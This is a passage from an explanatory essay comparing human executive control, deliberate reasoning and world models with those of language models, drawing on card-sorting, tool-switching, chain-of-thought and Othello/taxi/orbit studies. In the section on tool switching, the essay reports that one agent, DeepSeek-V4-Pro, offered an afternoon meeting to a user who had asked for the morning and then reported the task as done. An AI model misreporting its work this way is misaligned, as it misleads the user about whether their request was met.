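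Accuracy also fell when Wang and Sun kept the text length constant and increased only the number of competing values, so longer text was not the whole explanation. Models with more parameters resisted interference better, but models with longer context windows did not. Telling the models to forget the earlier values helped very little.

Wang and Sun contrast this with earlier experiments on people, in which interference largely levelled off and instructions to forget worked. They suggest that people can detach an old value from its category and that models can't. This may be right, but few people could follow 46 categories through 18,400 updates without writing anything down. With a notepad, a person would replace each old value, and an agent could do the same with a few lines of code. The experiment shows more about what a model can do by reading its context than about what an agent can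 do when it keeps a separate record of the current values.

### Confidence as a check on performance

Executive control also depends on noticing when an answer is likely to be wrong. Hou and colleagues asked two-choice questions and had the models rate their confidence. The models were right 66 per cent of the time and their confidence averaged 86 per cent, compared with 72 and 79 per cent for people.

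Confidence is more useful for control when it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers measure this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.71 and the models 0.57, though the nine largest models scored about 0.69.

In the 41 models that gave enough usable data, the probabilities that the models assigned to the two options before choosing one scored 0.76, slightly better than people's reports. These probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' stated confidence reflected it poorly. The two measures were only weakly related within each model. Neither shows whether a model would use this information, for example by rechecking a doubtful answer.

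In a related task, participants judged whether strings of letters followed a hidden grammar and then bet one or two sweets on each answer. Thirty-seven of the 54 models always placed the same bet. Google's Gemma 3 27B was right 87 per cent of the time but always bet low. When Hou and colleagues replaced the amounts with the letters A and B and then swapped which amount each letter stood for, 30 of 51 models chose the same letter at least nine times in ten. The models were mostly showing a preference for a label, so their bets are poor evidence of how confident they were or whether they could judge their own accuracy.

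### Sorting cards when the rule changes

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a participant must work out the matching rule from feedback. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used both pictures and descriptions. In one item, the participant must match two red triangles to one of four options: two green triangles, four yellow squares, three blue stars or one red circle. The answer is the red circle if the rule is colour and the green triangles if it is number or shape.

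After five correct answers in a row, the rule changes without warning. The easier version has six rules in sequence and the score is

S = (1/6) Σ 5/gᵢ

where gᵢ is the number of guesses the participant needed for rule i, and a rule they never completed adds nothing. Someone who guesses the first rule immediately and makes just one mistake after each change scores (1 + 5 × 5/6)/6, or about 0.86. A score in the low 0.80s is therefore close to faultless.

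Eleven people averaged 0.82 on the easier text version when working from memory, and 0.86 when they could see their previous answers and the feedback. GPT-5 scored 0.85, Grok 4.1 Fast 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.83, all with the history in context. Several models also matched people on the harder version, which adds background colour as a possible rule. On this evidence, the best models of 2025 could abandon a rule and find a new one about as efficiently as people.

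Other models failed in a way that resembles how patients with frontal damage fail. Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open reasoning model, scored only 0.23 on the easier text version. When feedback had ruled out at least one rule, it returned to a rejected rule 73 per cent of the time. Unlike patients with frontal damage, it also often had trouble finding the first rule.

Some models scored much lower when the test used pictures instead of text, although the rules were the same. Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 0.84 with text to 0.11 with pictures, and OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 0.79 to 0.35. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better with pictures, at 0.86. A researcher who had tested Grok only on pictures might have concluded that it couldn't change rules, but its text score shows that it could.

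The six older models tested by de Langis and colleagues all scored well below the 70 to 80 per cent accuracy typical of people, even when the instructions explained a strategy for responding to feedback. Two small reasoning models did better on the flanker task but not on card sorting. GPT-5 and several other models have since reached the human range, so the earlier result does not apply to language models in general. The human comparison in the later study is rough because it rests on only 11 people, aged 18 to 29.

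### Forgetting and failing to use what is visible

Haznitrama and colleagues claim more broadly that people mainly have trouble remembering the state of a task, while models have trouble using information they already have. The evidence comes from a search task in which a token is hidden in one of several boxes. Once the participant finds the token, it moves to a box that has not held it before. Participants lose points for opening a box that could not contain a token or reopening one they know is empty.

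The same 11 people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see all their earlier moves. They said forgetting was their main problem. The models always had the earlier moves in context, but on the hardest picture-only version, which has 12 boxes and two kinds of token, GPT-5 scored 0.63 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.005.

However, many of these failures came from misreading the pictures. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's guesses named a position with no box. When the researchers added a text description to the pictures, GPT-5's score rose to 0.99. With text alone, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made no scoring errors on the hard version, while people who could see their earlier moves scored 0.97.

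The contrast between human forgetting and a model's poor use of its context describes some weaker models, but not the best models of 2025 when they work in text. On the same hard text version, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.87 and o4-mini 0.81, mainly because they reopened boxes that their own history showed to be empty or used up. A person with that history in view rarely makes such mistakes.

### Whether the tests measure the same abilities in models

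Psychologists value these tests partly because people's results form a pattern. Miyake and colleagues found that inhibition, updating and shifting are related but distinct abilities. De Langis and colleagues found no similar connection between memory span and the other executive tasks in their six models, though six is a very small sample.

Hou and colleagues divided the tasks into the usual groups, such as working memory and cognitive control. Across their 54 models, they tested whether a model's scores on some tasks in a group helped predict its scores on the others. The groups improved the predictions by only 3 per cent, which could have been chance, since about 15 per cent of random groupings did at least as well. General performance across all the tasks was a better predictor and rose strongly with model size.

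The analysis covers only 13 tasks, so this result does not prove that models lack distinct abilities. The researchers also could not reliably show that people and models differ in how strongly scores on related tasks correlate. Still, we may learn less about a model than about a person from a good score on a test of inhibition. Someone who does well on several such tests has probably shown something about their general self-control, whereas a model may just be good at that type of question.

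### When an agent's tools stop working

An agent may have to change its approach during real work, when nobody has announced a test. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) builds a version of card sorting from software tools. The agent has to arrange meetings, and it has three groups of tools for finding a free time. The groups do the same job under different names, but only one works at any time, and the working group changes without warning after turns 15, 40 and 65. Tools in the other groups return only a failure message.

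To measure adaptation, Ye takes the share of an agent's calls that go to the working group after each change and multiplies these shares together. An agent that sends half its calls there after each of three changes scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.13. Ye separately measures how often the agent completes the task.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average adaptation score of only 0.14. But it completed 87 per cent of the tasks after the first switch to a group of tools that had never worked before, and nearly all of them when an earlier group started working again. It usually found the right tools but kept calling the others as well. In a small test of six runs, Claude Opus 4.8 spread its calls in a similar way when a new group started working, but it quickly settled on the working tools when a familiar group returned.

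DeepSeek-V4-Pro got stuck more often. In one run it relied on the first group from the start and kept using it after two changes. It wrote "All failed" in its reasoning, then drafted a message proposing 1:30 p.m., a time from a time-zone tool, although the user had asked for the morning. It repeated the same routine for the next 25 turns.

Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had last succeeded, avoid mixing tool groups, and "switch immediately to a different tool group the moment it fails".

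| Model | Adaptation score without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

GPT-5.5 clearly could already concentrate on the working tools, since the model itself didn't change. Its low score reflected its default behaviour. Calling several tools can be sensible when extra calls carry no penalty and any of them might fail. The test scored it on using as few as possible, which nobody had asked it to do. DeepSeek's improvement is different because, by default, it often left the task unfinished.

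The instruction also gives away much of the solution, whereas people doing ordinary card sorting have to discover for themselves that they should drop a rule that no longer works. Ye also tried a smaller hint, a message saying that the failed tool was temporarily unavailable. This hardly changed the adaptation scores of GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek, although there were only four or five runs of each. Instructions on how to respond to a failure helped more than notice that one had occurred.

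Even the full instruction made little difference for MiMo-V2.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. That looks more like the goal neglect seen in some patients with frontal lobe damage. Ye didn't test any people, so it is unclear how many office workers would also keep trying a familiar booking system after it broke.

### Keeping to a goal over many turns

None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026. Ye's test comes closest to sustained work, because each run lasts 90 turns. To complete a task, the agent had to use a working tool, gather the necessary supporting information and avoid actions the user hadn't requested, such as sending an email. After the third change of tools, GPT-5.5 still completed 69 to 99 per cent of its tasks, depending on which group of tools had started working.

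These tasks require an agent to keep to the user's request through several actions and change its approach when something fails. If GPT-5.5 lost track of its instructions as easily as GPT-4o did on long lists of coloured words, it probably could not have completed so many of them. Patel describes executive control as essential for following instructions over long periods, so the result is evidence against the view that language models have little of it.

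It is weaker evidence about projects that last for hours, because the user reminds the agent of its aim with a new request at every turn, and the requests are all of the same kind. On longer projects, a harness can also store notes and repeat the goal, so success may depend heavily on the software around the model. An agent can also fail because it lacks some knowledge, even if it has kept track of its goal throughout.

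Laboratory tests isolate control better than long tasks do, because a Stroop item requires almost no knowledge and the tempting mistake is known in advance. But they mostly score the first response, while long tasks allow time for repairs. A programmer who types the wrong variable name, sees a test fail and corrects it has had a lapse of attention but kept to the goal. An agent can likewise succeed on long tasks despite frequent lapses of the kind the Stroop task detects, provided that the agent or its harness catches them. Errors that don't cause a test to fail are harder to catch. For example, DeepSeek's agent offered an afternoon meeting to someone who had asked for the morning, then reported that the task was done.

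## Deliberate reasoning and chains of thought

Psychologists call slow, effortful thinking deliberation, and a large part of it is catching one's own mistakes. Someone checking whether a sofa will fit through a door, for example, measures both, tries to picture the sofa on its side, doubts one of the measurements and measures again. Before it answers, a reasoning model writes a chain of thought that looks similar, with intermediate results, expressions of doubt and second attempts. The resemblance could be superficial, so researchers have tested whether models write more on problems that take people longer, and whether the written steps produce the answer.

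### How rewards for right answers produce checking

Take the puzzle "Which two-digit number is three times the sum of its digits?" A reasoning model might write something like this invented trace, though real ones are usually much longer:

> Call the digits a and b. Then 10a + b = 3a + 3b, so 7a = 4b. That gives a = 4 and b = 7, so the number is 47. Check: 4 + 7 = 11, and three times 11 is 33, not 47. Wait, I added b when I should have subtracted it. 7a = 2b, so a = 2 and b = 7. Check: 2 + 7 = 9, and three times 9 is 27. The answer is 27.

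The trace begins with a subgoal, turning the puzzle into an equation. It then tests the result against the question and goes back to the faulty step.

Developers don't have to program any of this. A base model was trained on many worked solutions and many examples of people correcting themselves, so it sometimes writes "check" on its own. Reinforcement learning makes this more common wherever it helps. Suppose the model makes the slip in half its attempts, checks its result in one attempt out of five, and always fixes the slip when it checks. Then all the attempts with a check are right and so are half of the others, for a total of 60 per cent. Under the scoring rule DeepSeek used, a right attempt scores +0.82 and a wrong one −1.22. Attempts with a check therefore average +0.82, and attempts without one average −0.20. Training makes checking more likely as a result, even though the rule scores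 only whether the answer is right.

Subgoals and backtracking can become more common in the same way. But the reward applies to the whole attempt, so a right answer also reinforces any useless steps that came before it, and a model can learn pointless checks along with useful ones.

### The cost-of-thinking study

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same problems. The seven types included sums in digits, sums in words, syllogisms, questions about relations between things, and intuitive judgements about causes. The hardest type was the ARC challenge, in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid.

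The researchers timed people to the millisecond. For the models, they counted the tokens in the chain of thought. *The cost of thinking*, the McGovern Institute's news article on the study, explains that they did this because a model's running time depends heavily on the computer. They then calculated the correlation between people's times and the models' token counts, which measures how closely the two rise and fall together. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relation.

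*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the correlation between DeepSeek-R1's token counts and people's times averaged 0.57 between problems of the same type and reached 0.97 between types. The 0.57 is more informative because it compares one sum with another or one syllogism with another. At that level, token counts account for roughly a third of the variation in people's times within a type. The 0.97 rests on only seven averages, and any solver would probably need more work for a grid puzzle than for a sum. Five other open models showed a similar pattern.

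Fedorenko calls the convergence "really quite striking", since developers want correct answers and don't care whether a model reaches them as a person would. The researchers do not conclude that the models recreate human intelligence. They say it is still unknown whether models represent information as the brain does, how those representations become solutions, and whether models can handle problems that need knowledge of the world not spelled out in their training texts. In replies to critics, they defended the match as a similarity in how effort relates to a problem's demands, not as evidence that people and models use the same algorithm.

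### What the token counts measure

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, varied the length of the chain of thought in GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on six of the seven tasks. Removing, shortening or lengthening the chain hardly affected accuracy on five of the six. In a set of 12 sums, the model wrote about as much for one-digit numbers as for two-digit numbers, while people took longer over the two-digit ones. Vankov and colleagues suspect that models have simply learned from training examples in which harder problems came with longer solutions.

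Hu and Wang tested the same model and a smaller version on a larger set of sums. They compared easier and harder sums, such as those without and with carrying, at three settings of reasoning effort. The models used more tokens on the harder sums in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying reliably slowed people down when the sums were written in digits but not when they were written in words, and GPT-OSS-120B showed the same difference. A general tendency to write more for problems that look difficult is unlikely to produce such a specific pattern.

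Hu and Wang also cite an experiment in which researchers trained smaller models to imitate the written reasoning of a model trained with reinforcement learning. The smaller models also wrote long chains, but their average correlation with people's times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the original model. Imitating long solutions is therefore not enough to explain the match, but it is less clear whether reinforcement learning is necessary.

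*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) uses problems whose form gives no clue to their difficulty. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "They had to make it seem like part of the act". The solver has to decide whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance. The 120 participants each saw 40 of the 160 problems. After controlling for text length, the correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, reached 0.20 when told to think step by step. DeepSeek-R1's 0.33 was not significantly higher, so the experiment did not show that training for reasoning had brought the model closer to people.

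These figures all compare one problem with another, and they show that largely the same problems are hard for people and models. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) instead compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. Reasoning models spent more tokens on their wrong attempts, while people spent less time on theirs. People may answer on impulse or decide that a puzzle isn't worth the trouble, whereas training that rewards only right answers gives a model no incentive to stop early.

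The agreement also has exceptions. According to The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*, DeepSeek-R1 used about 300 more tokens to square a number than to add numbers and then square the result.

### Model traces and people thinking aloud

A token count measures how much a model writes but not how it approaches the problem. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025) listed 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science, including setting goals, checking a step, working backwards from the goal, and judging what one knows and can do, which they call self-awareness. They used GPT-4.1 to find these elements in 192,709 traces, most of them from 16 open text models. They also collected 54 human traces by recording 18 people thinking aloud.

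The researchers compared a small set of human and model traces by hand. Self-awareness was strongly present in 49 per cent of the human traces and 19 per cent of the models'. For abstraction (drawing a general principle from particular cases), the figures were 54 and 36 per cent. The models worked backwards from the goal more often than people did.

One of the problems is whether dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off. They can't, because every domino covers one black and one white square, and the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. One person solved it in 166 tokens, without checking. DeepSeek-R1 took 7,632. It listed the squares along the diagonal, returned several times to whether the corners matched in colour, and reached the right conclusion for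 a muddled reason. It wrote that the black and white counts were balanced but that the parity of the row and column numbers was not, although that parity determines a square's colour. The puzzle is well known, so the person may have remembered the solution.

The lengths were reversed on an open-ended problem, designing a reform of American health care, where the person used 2,071 tokens and the model 747. The person looked up types of health system, ranked them on several criteria and was surprised by which one came first. The model broke the problem into parts and listed familiar measures. Some of the difference arose because the people could search the web and had to say their searches aloud.

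Kargupta and colleagues found that models used a narrower range of elements on open-ended problems, although a wider range was associated with success on them. Human annotators of the traces also noticed that models often rechecked claims and failed to use the results of earlier checks. One would expect this if training sometimes rewards checks that do nothing.

On problems with a fixed procedure, backtracking was slightly more common in failed attempts. But a model is more likely to backtrack when an attempt is already going wrong, so this doesn't show that backtracking hurts performance.

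Changing the model's approach is a better test. The researchers turned the sequences of elements most typical of successful traces into instructions and gave them to 15 models on about 50 problems of each type. The largest gain was 72 per cent, for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3-7B-Think on dilemmas. This gain is relative, equivalent to going from 50 to 86 per cent correct. The average gain was only 2 per cent. Qwen3-14B improved by 22.5 per cent on average, while the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepScaleR got 52.6 per cent worse. On design problems, every model fell to zero.

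Some models could evidently reason better than they did by default, much as GPT-5.5 could concentrate on working tools once Ye told it to. The gains were largest on open-ended problems, but the evidence there is weakest because those problems have no correct answer. GPT-4o instead graded each response against one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a higher grade may partly mean that the response was more like Claude's.

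### Whether the written steps produce the answer

A chain of thought can help a model without describing how it gets its answer. Arthur cites work by Pfau and colleagues in which meaningless filler tokens could replace written reasoning on some tasks. This works because each extra token gives the network another pass, in which it can use its internal activity from earlier tokens, even if those were only dots.

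The transformer's design limits what filler can do. Activity at one token can influence later tokens only in higher layers, so a result can get back to the bottom layer only as a written token. If a model has 60 layers and a calculation needs 500 steps, each depending on the last, the text must carry some of the results. However, the words need not mean the same thing to the model as to a reader. De Varda notes that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right.

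One way to test whether a model relies on its written steps is to alter one. In the digit puzzle, an experimenter could change "7a = 2b" to "7a = 3b" and let the model continue. If it answered 37, it would be using the written equation. If it answered 27 without correcting the equation, it must have found the answer some other way.

How much the written steps matter depends on the task. They made little difference to most of the problems Vankov and colleagues tried, but they mattered more in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026). There, people and models had to gather uncertain evidence and then decide, and extended reasoning was the main thing that separated good performance from poor. Recent models can solve more problems without written reasoning than earlier ones could.

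An external program can also do the checking that a model would otherwise have to do in its chain of thought. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) reports tests on mathematical proofs that a program could verify. On one set of problems, a single attempt with full written reasoning solved 34.8 per cent. Several attempts without it, checked by the program, solved 36.4 per cent and used about a quarter as many tokens in total.

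Many people talk themselves through a difficult task, and *Private speech* likens reasoning traces to this inner speech. But the research on aphasia suggests that much human reasoning does not depend on language. People thinking aloud may also leave out steps or give an explanation they made up afterwards. So a mismatch between a model's words and its computation doesn't show that the model isn't reasoning.

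Unlike a standard language model, a person can think about a problem for minutes without inner speech, using each thought as the starting point for the next. The model has to do its long deliberation in text because a single pass through a transformer allows only a limited number of steps.

### The invariant subspace problem

All these experiments use problems with known answers, so a model may be reassembling solutions it has read. The result hardest to explain this way is from 2 December 2026, when Anthropic published a five-page paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades.

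The problem concerns operators, which are linear rules for moving the points of a space. A subspace is invariant if the operator keeps all its points inside it. Turning a flat sheet by 90 degrees about its centre moves every line through the centre, so no such line is invariant. If the coordinates can be complex numbers, however, there is always an invariant line. The quarter turn sends (x, y) to (−y, x), so it sends the point (1, i) to (−i, 1), which is −i times (1, i) and therefore lies on the same complex line.

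The same is true in any finite number of dimensions above one, but an infinite number allows stranger operators. One such operator acts on endless lists of complex numbers by putting a zero at the front and moving everything else along one place. It doesn't keep any single line in place. But a list that starts with zero still starts with zero afterwards, so those lists form an invariant subspace. The question was whether every bounded operator (one that cannot stretch distances by more than some fixed factor) on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. A Hilbert space has well-behaved lengths and angles. Mathematicians already knew of operators without such a subspace on some Banach spaces, a broader class of spaces with lengths but not necessarily angles.

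Claude's paper proves that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no by constructing an operator with no nontrivial invariant subspace. An internal research model produced the argument, and Anthropic's researchers read it, confirmed it and improved the presentation. The proof also passed a machine check, as Antipov (2026) reported in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("Five pages against a century of research"). *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild of the formal proof, which passed three proof checkers. The audit also confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces, not just Banach spaces.

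Claude can't have copied the answer, because nobody had one. The proof also can't merely sound right, because a proof checker rejects any step that does not follow. Claude did recombine known definitions and techniques, but so does almost every human mathematician, and recombination of this kind is a form of reasoning. "Recombining familiar text", in the sense of stringing together passages that usually go together, doesn't explain how the argument came out valid.

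Checking alone could not have produced the proof, though the model may have made a huge number of attempts and a checker may have picked out the one that worked. If a five-page proof has about 3,000 tokens, and each token could plausibly have been either of two options, there are 2³⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, or about 10⁹⁰³. Even if a vast number of them were valid proofs, a search would succeed only if the model strongly favoured promising steps.

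The result is much weaker evidence of how Claude found the proof. A finished proof doesn't record how many approaches failed, whether the idea came from the Banach-space examples, or how much of the search took place in writing. Human mathematicians also leave most of this out of their papers, but historians can sometimes recover it from their letters and notebooks. To recover it for Claude, researchers would need the model's full working and experiments on its internal activity. Results from DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS are a poor substitute, because those models are much weaker and were tested on problems that took people seconds or minutes.

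## World models in people and in language models

People who deny that language models reason often say that these systems lack a world model. On their view, someone carrying a full tray can foresee that it will tip if a guest takes the heavy jug from one end, whereas a language model has only read sentences about trays. In this debate, a world model is an internal representation whose structure matches some part of the world and which a system uses to predict or plan. Researchers use the term in several senses, and strong evidence for a world model in one sense may be no evidence for one in another.

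### Three senses of "world model"

In the weakest sense, a system has a world model if an observer can read information about the world from its internal state. A tree has one because its rings record past rainfall, even though the tree doesn't use them to predict future rainfall. Language models have one too. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) mentions work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found the geographical coordinates of places inside language models.

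A stronger sense of "world model" requires the system to use the representation. A driver who wrongly believes that the post office is north of the river will set off north. Researchers can test for this by changing the representation and checking whether the system's behavior changes, as they did with planned rhymes.

In the strongest sense, a world model is causal and can be used to answer "what if" questions about things that have never happened. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, so a system that only predicts can rely on it. Someone with a causal model also knows that pushing the needle down won't bring rain. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) makes a similar distinction between predicting what happens next and capturing the mechanism that causes it.

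### Craik, Tolman and Johnson-Laird

The psychologist Kenneth Craik introduced the human version of the idea in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), proposing that an animal carries a small-scale model of reality in its head and can try out actions on the model before risking them. One of his examples was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys. Its parts move in the same relations to one another as the influences on the tide, so an operator can use it to predict the height of next month's tides even though it looks nothing like the sea.

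Edward Tolman applied a related idea to navigation in "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men" (1948), which *Cognitive Maps in Bemazed Rats, and Humans* (Mapping as Process) calls a classic. Many psychologists then thought that a rat in a maze learned a chain of responses, such as turning left at the first corner. Tolman and colleagues taught rats a roundabout route to food, blocked it, and offered 18 new paths in different directions. Just over a third of the rats chose the path that led most directly to where the food had been. Critics later pointed out that a lamp had shone near the food, so the rats may have headed for the light.

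In *Mental Models* (1983), Philip Johnson-Laird extended the idea to verbal reasoning. If the bakery is left of the bank and the café is right of the bank, only one order is possible. Most people can imagine it and see that the bakery is left of the café. If the bakery and the café are both left of the bank, two orders are possible. People make more mistakes on problems like the second one, as one would expect if they imagine one order and overlook the other.

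### A network trained on Othello moves

In the board game Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of the discs, and a list of earlier moves doesn't show these directly.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3, and the researchers did not give the network the rules or show it a board. In new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. The researchers also trained a version on data that left out every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This version's error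 rate on the ordinary test games was only 0.02 per cent, so it could not have been reproducing memorised games.

The researchers then trained a second small network, called a probe, to work out the contents of each square from the first network's internal activity. At the best layer, the probe misidentified 1.7 per cent of the squares, compared with more than 25 per cent when the first network was untrained. This shows only that the state of the board could be read from the trained network's activity.

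To test whether the network used the board, Li and colleagues changed its activity until the probe indicated a different state for one square. If the network relied on this representation, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Across 1,000 test positions, its predictions averaged 0.12 errors, while its original predictions would have averaged 2.68 if judged against the altered boards. The edits worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce.

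In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the same network represented discs as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than as black and white. With these labels, a very simple probe read the board with up to 99.6 per cent accuracy. But from about the middle of a game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the complete board became readable. It must therefore have had another way of finding some moves, perhaps because most empty squares are legal late in the game. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions at that stage, so it seems to have used both methods.

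These experiments are good evidence that training on sequences can produce a representation that the network uses. But the Othello network, like the network that learned modular addition, did only one task, so it is weak evidence about large language models.

### A network trained on taxi routes

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) ask whether legal predictions are enough to show that a network has learned a model of its world. They give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will almost always make a legal move because the columns are rarely full.

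The main experiment used journeys between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. Each training text gave a start, a destination and a list of turns. One network learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and one from random routes. Nearly all the turns the networks predicted were possible, and 97 per cent of the first network's complete routes were the shortest available.

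The researchers then compared pairs of journeys that had reached the same corner by different streets and had the same destination. Both journeys have the same options left, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for both. Out of a perfect 1, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50.

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map that each network's routes implied. The maps contained streets that ran in impossible directions or had to pass above other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, the researchers added errors to correct routes as often as a network made them. The map they reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

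Finally, they forced the networks to take detours by sometimes replacing the chosen turn with a random legal one. The table shows the percentage of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance at each turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest routes with altered distances | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random wanderings | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

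The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 tokens. At that length, if each turn had a 1 per cent chance of being a detour, about a third of journeys would include at least one. About a third of the first network's journeys failed, so a single detour probably caused most of these failures.

The failed detours in this study may owe as much to narrow training data as to the lack of a coherent map, although people often cite the two findings together as if one caused the other. The network that failed was trained only on perfect routes, which contain no examples of recovering from a wrong turn. The network trained on random wanderings also implied an impossible map, but it handled detours very well.

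### A network trained on planetary orbits

Johannes Kepler described the paths of the planets accurately but could not explain them. Isaac Newton later derived those paths from a law of force that also applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network could take the same step. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits in new systems almost perfectly.

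The researchers then gave the network further training on a small number of true forces and had it predict the rest. Newton's law is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance should therefore cut the force to a quarter. When software searched for a formula that fitted the network's predictions, it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance makes no difference at all. A comparison program that was given the true masses, positions and velocities led the software to Newton's law every time.

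Vafa and colleagues included two true force values from each test system in the additional training. Only the distance changes within a system, so anyone who knew Newton's law could have calculated the other forces from those two. This largely answers the objection that a light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network couldn't have worked out the force from the path alone.

The result is good evidence that accurate prediction does not guarantee a causal model, but it doesn't show that transformers cannot learn one. The network could predict the orbits with a geometrical method like Kepler's, without calculating a force. *From Kepler to Newton* argues that the assumptions built into a network influence the kind of world model it learns.

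The same researchers returned to Othello and trained networks to reconstruct the board. Even when a reconstruction was wrong, it often allowed the same legal moves as the real board, so the networks had recovered as much of the board as they needed to find a move. Learning to predict moves still helped with new tasks, though. When transformers were trained to report which colour had more discs, one that had already learned to predict moves was right 96 per cent of the time, against 75 per cent for one that started from scratch.

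### Tests on large language models

The networks in these experiments were small and were trained on only one kind of data. In 2024, Vafa, Chen and colleagues also gave general language models puzzles about the order in which three people were sitting. GPT-4, which was not a reasoning model, solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other.

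In 2025, Vafa, Chang and colleagues gave a small version of the orbit test to three reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the force given for ten of them, and had to fill in the other forces. Most of the answers were poor. However, the prompt called the forces "outcomes" without saying what they were, so the models had to recognise Newton's law in unlabelled numbers. Many people who know the law would also fail to do this.

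*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tests whether models can use a layout that they must infer from the text they are given. Most leading reasoning models predicted the next token reasonably well but had more trouble using the layout for a new task. Many did much better on that task than open models, especially when the places lay along a line, but none solved it completely. The Othello and taxi networks showed the same gap between prediction and use, but here it was smaller in the stronger models.

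A language model can also write down a world model for other software to use. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) had five language models turn descriptions of situations into formal games with players, actions and chance events. In the part of the study with reference answers, 134 of 135 games passed a strict mechanical check, but only 28 exactly matched the reference. Some of the others may have been reasonable alternatives, since one description can often support several formal versions. Planning software would still produce different advice depending on the version it received.

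Other researchers use the language model as the simulator. *World Models* (2026) describes a system called RAP, in which a language model predicts the consequences of possible steps and a search program explores the most promising ones. This is close to what Craik had in mind. RAP improved results in mathematics, planning and logic. The survey leaves open whether knowledge from text is enough for reliable planning or models also need to learn directly how an environment changes.

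### A theorem about general agents

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove mathematically that any agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. They define this model as the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

The proof shows how to extract these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a faulty vending machine delivers a snack on 70 per cent of presses. An experimenter lets the agent pursue either of two goals: get more than k snacks from ten presses, or get k or fewer. The chance of getting more than six snacks is 65 per cent, and of more than seven, 38 per cent. A competent agent will therefore choose the first goal when k is 6 and the second when k is 7. The experimenter can infer from this switch that the machine works about seven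 times in ten.

Let n be the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and let δ be its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. With δ = 0.2, for example, the agent succeeds at least 80 per cent as often as the best possible agent. The estimate P̂ then satisfies

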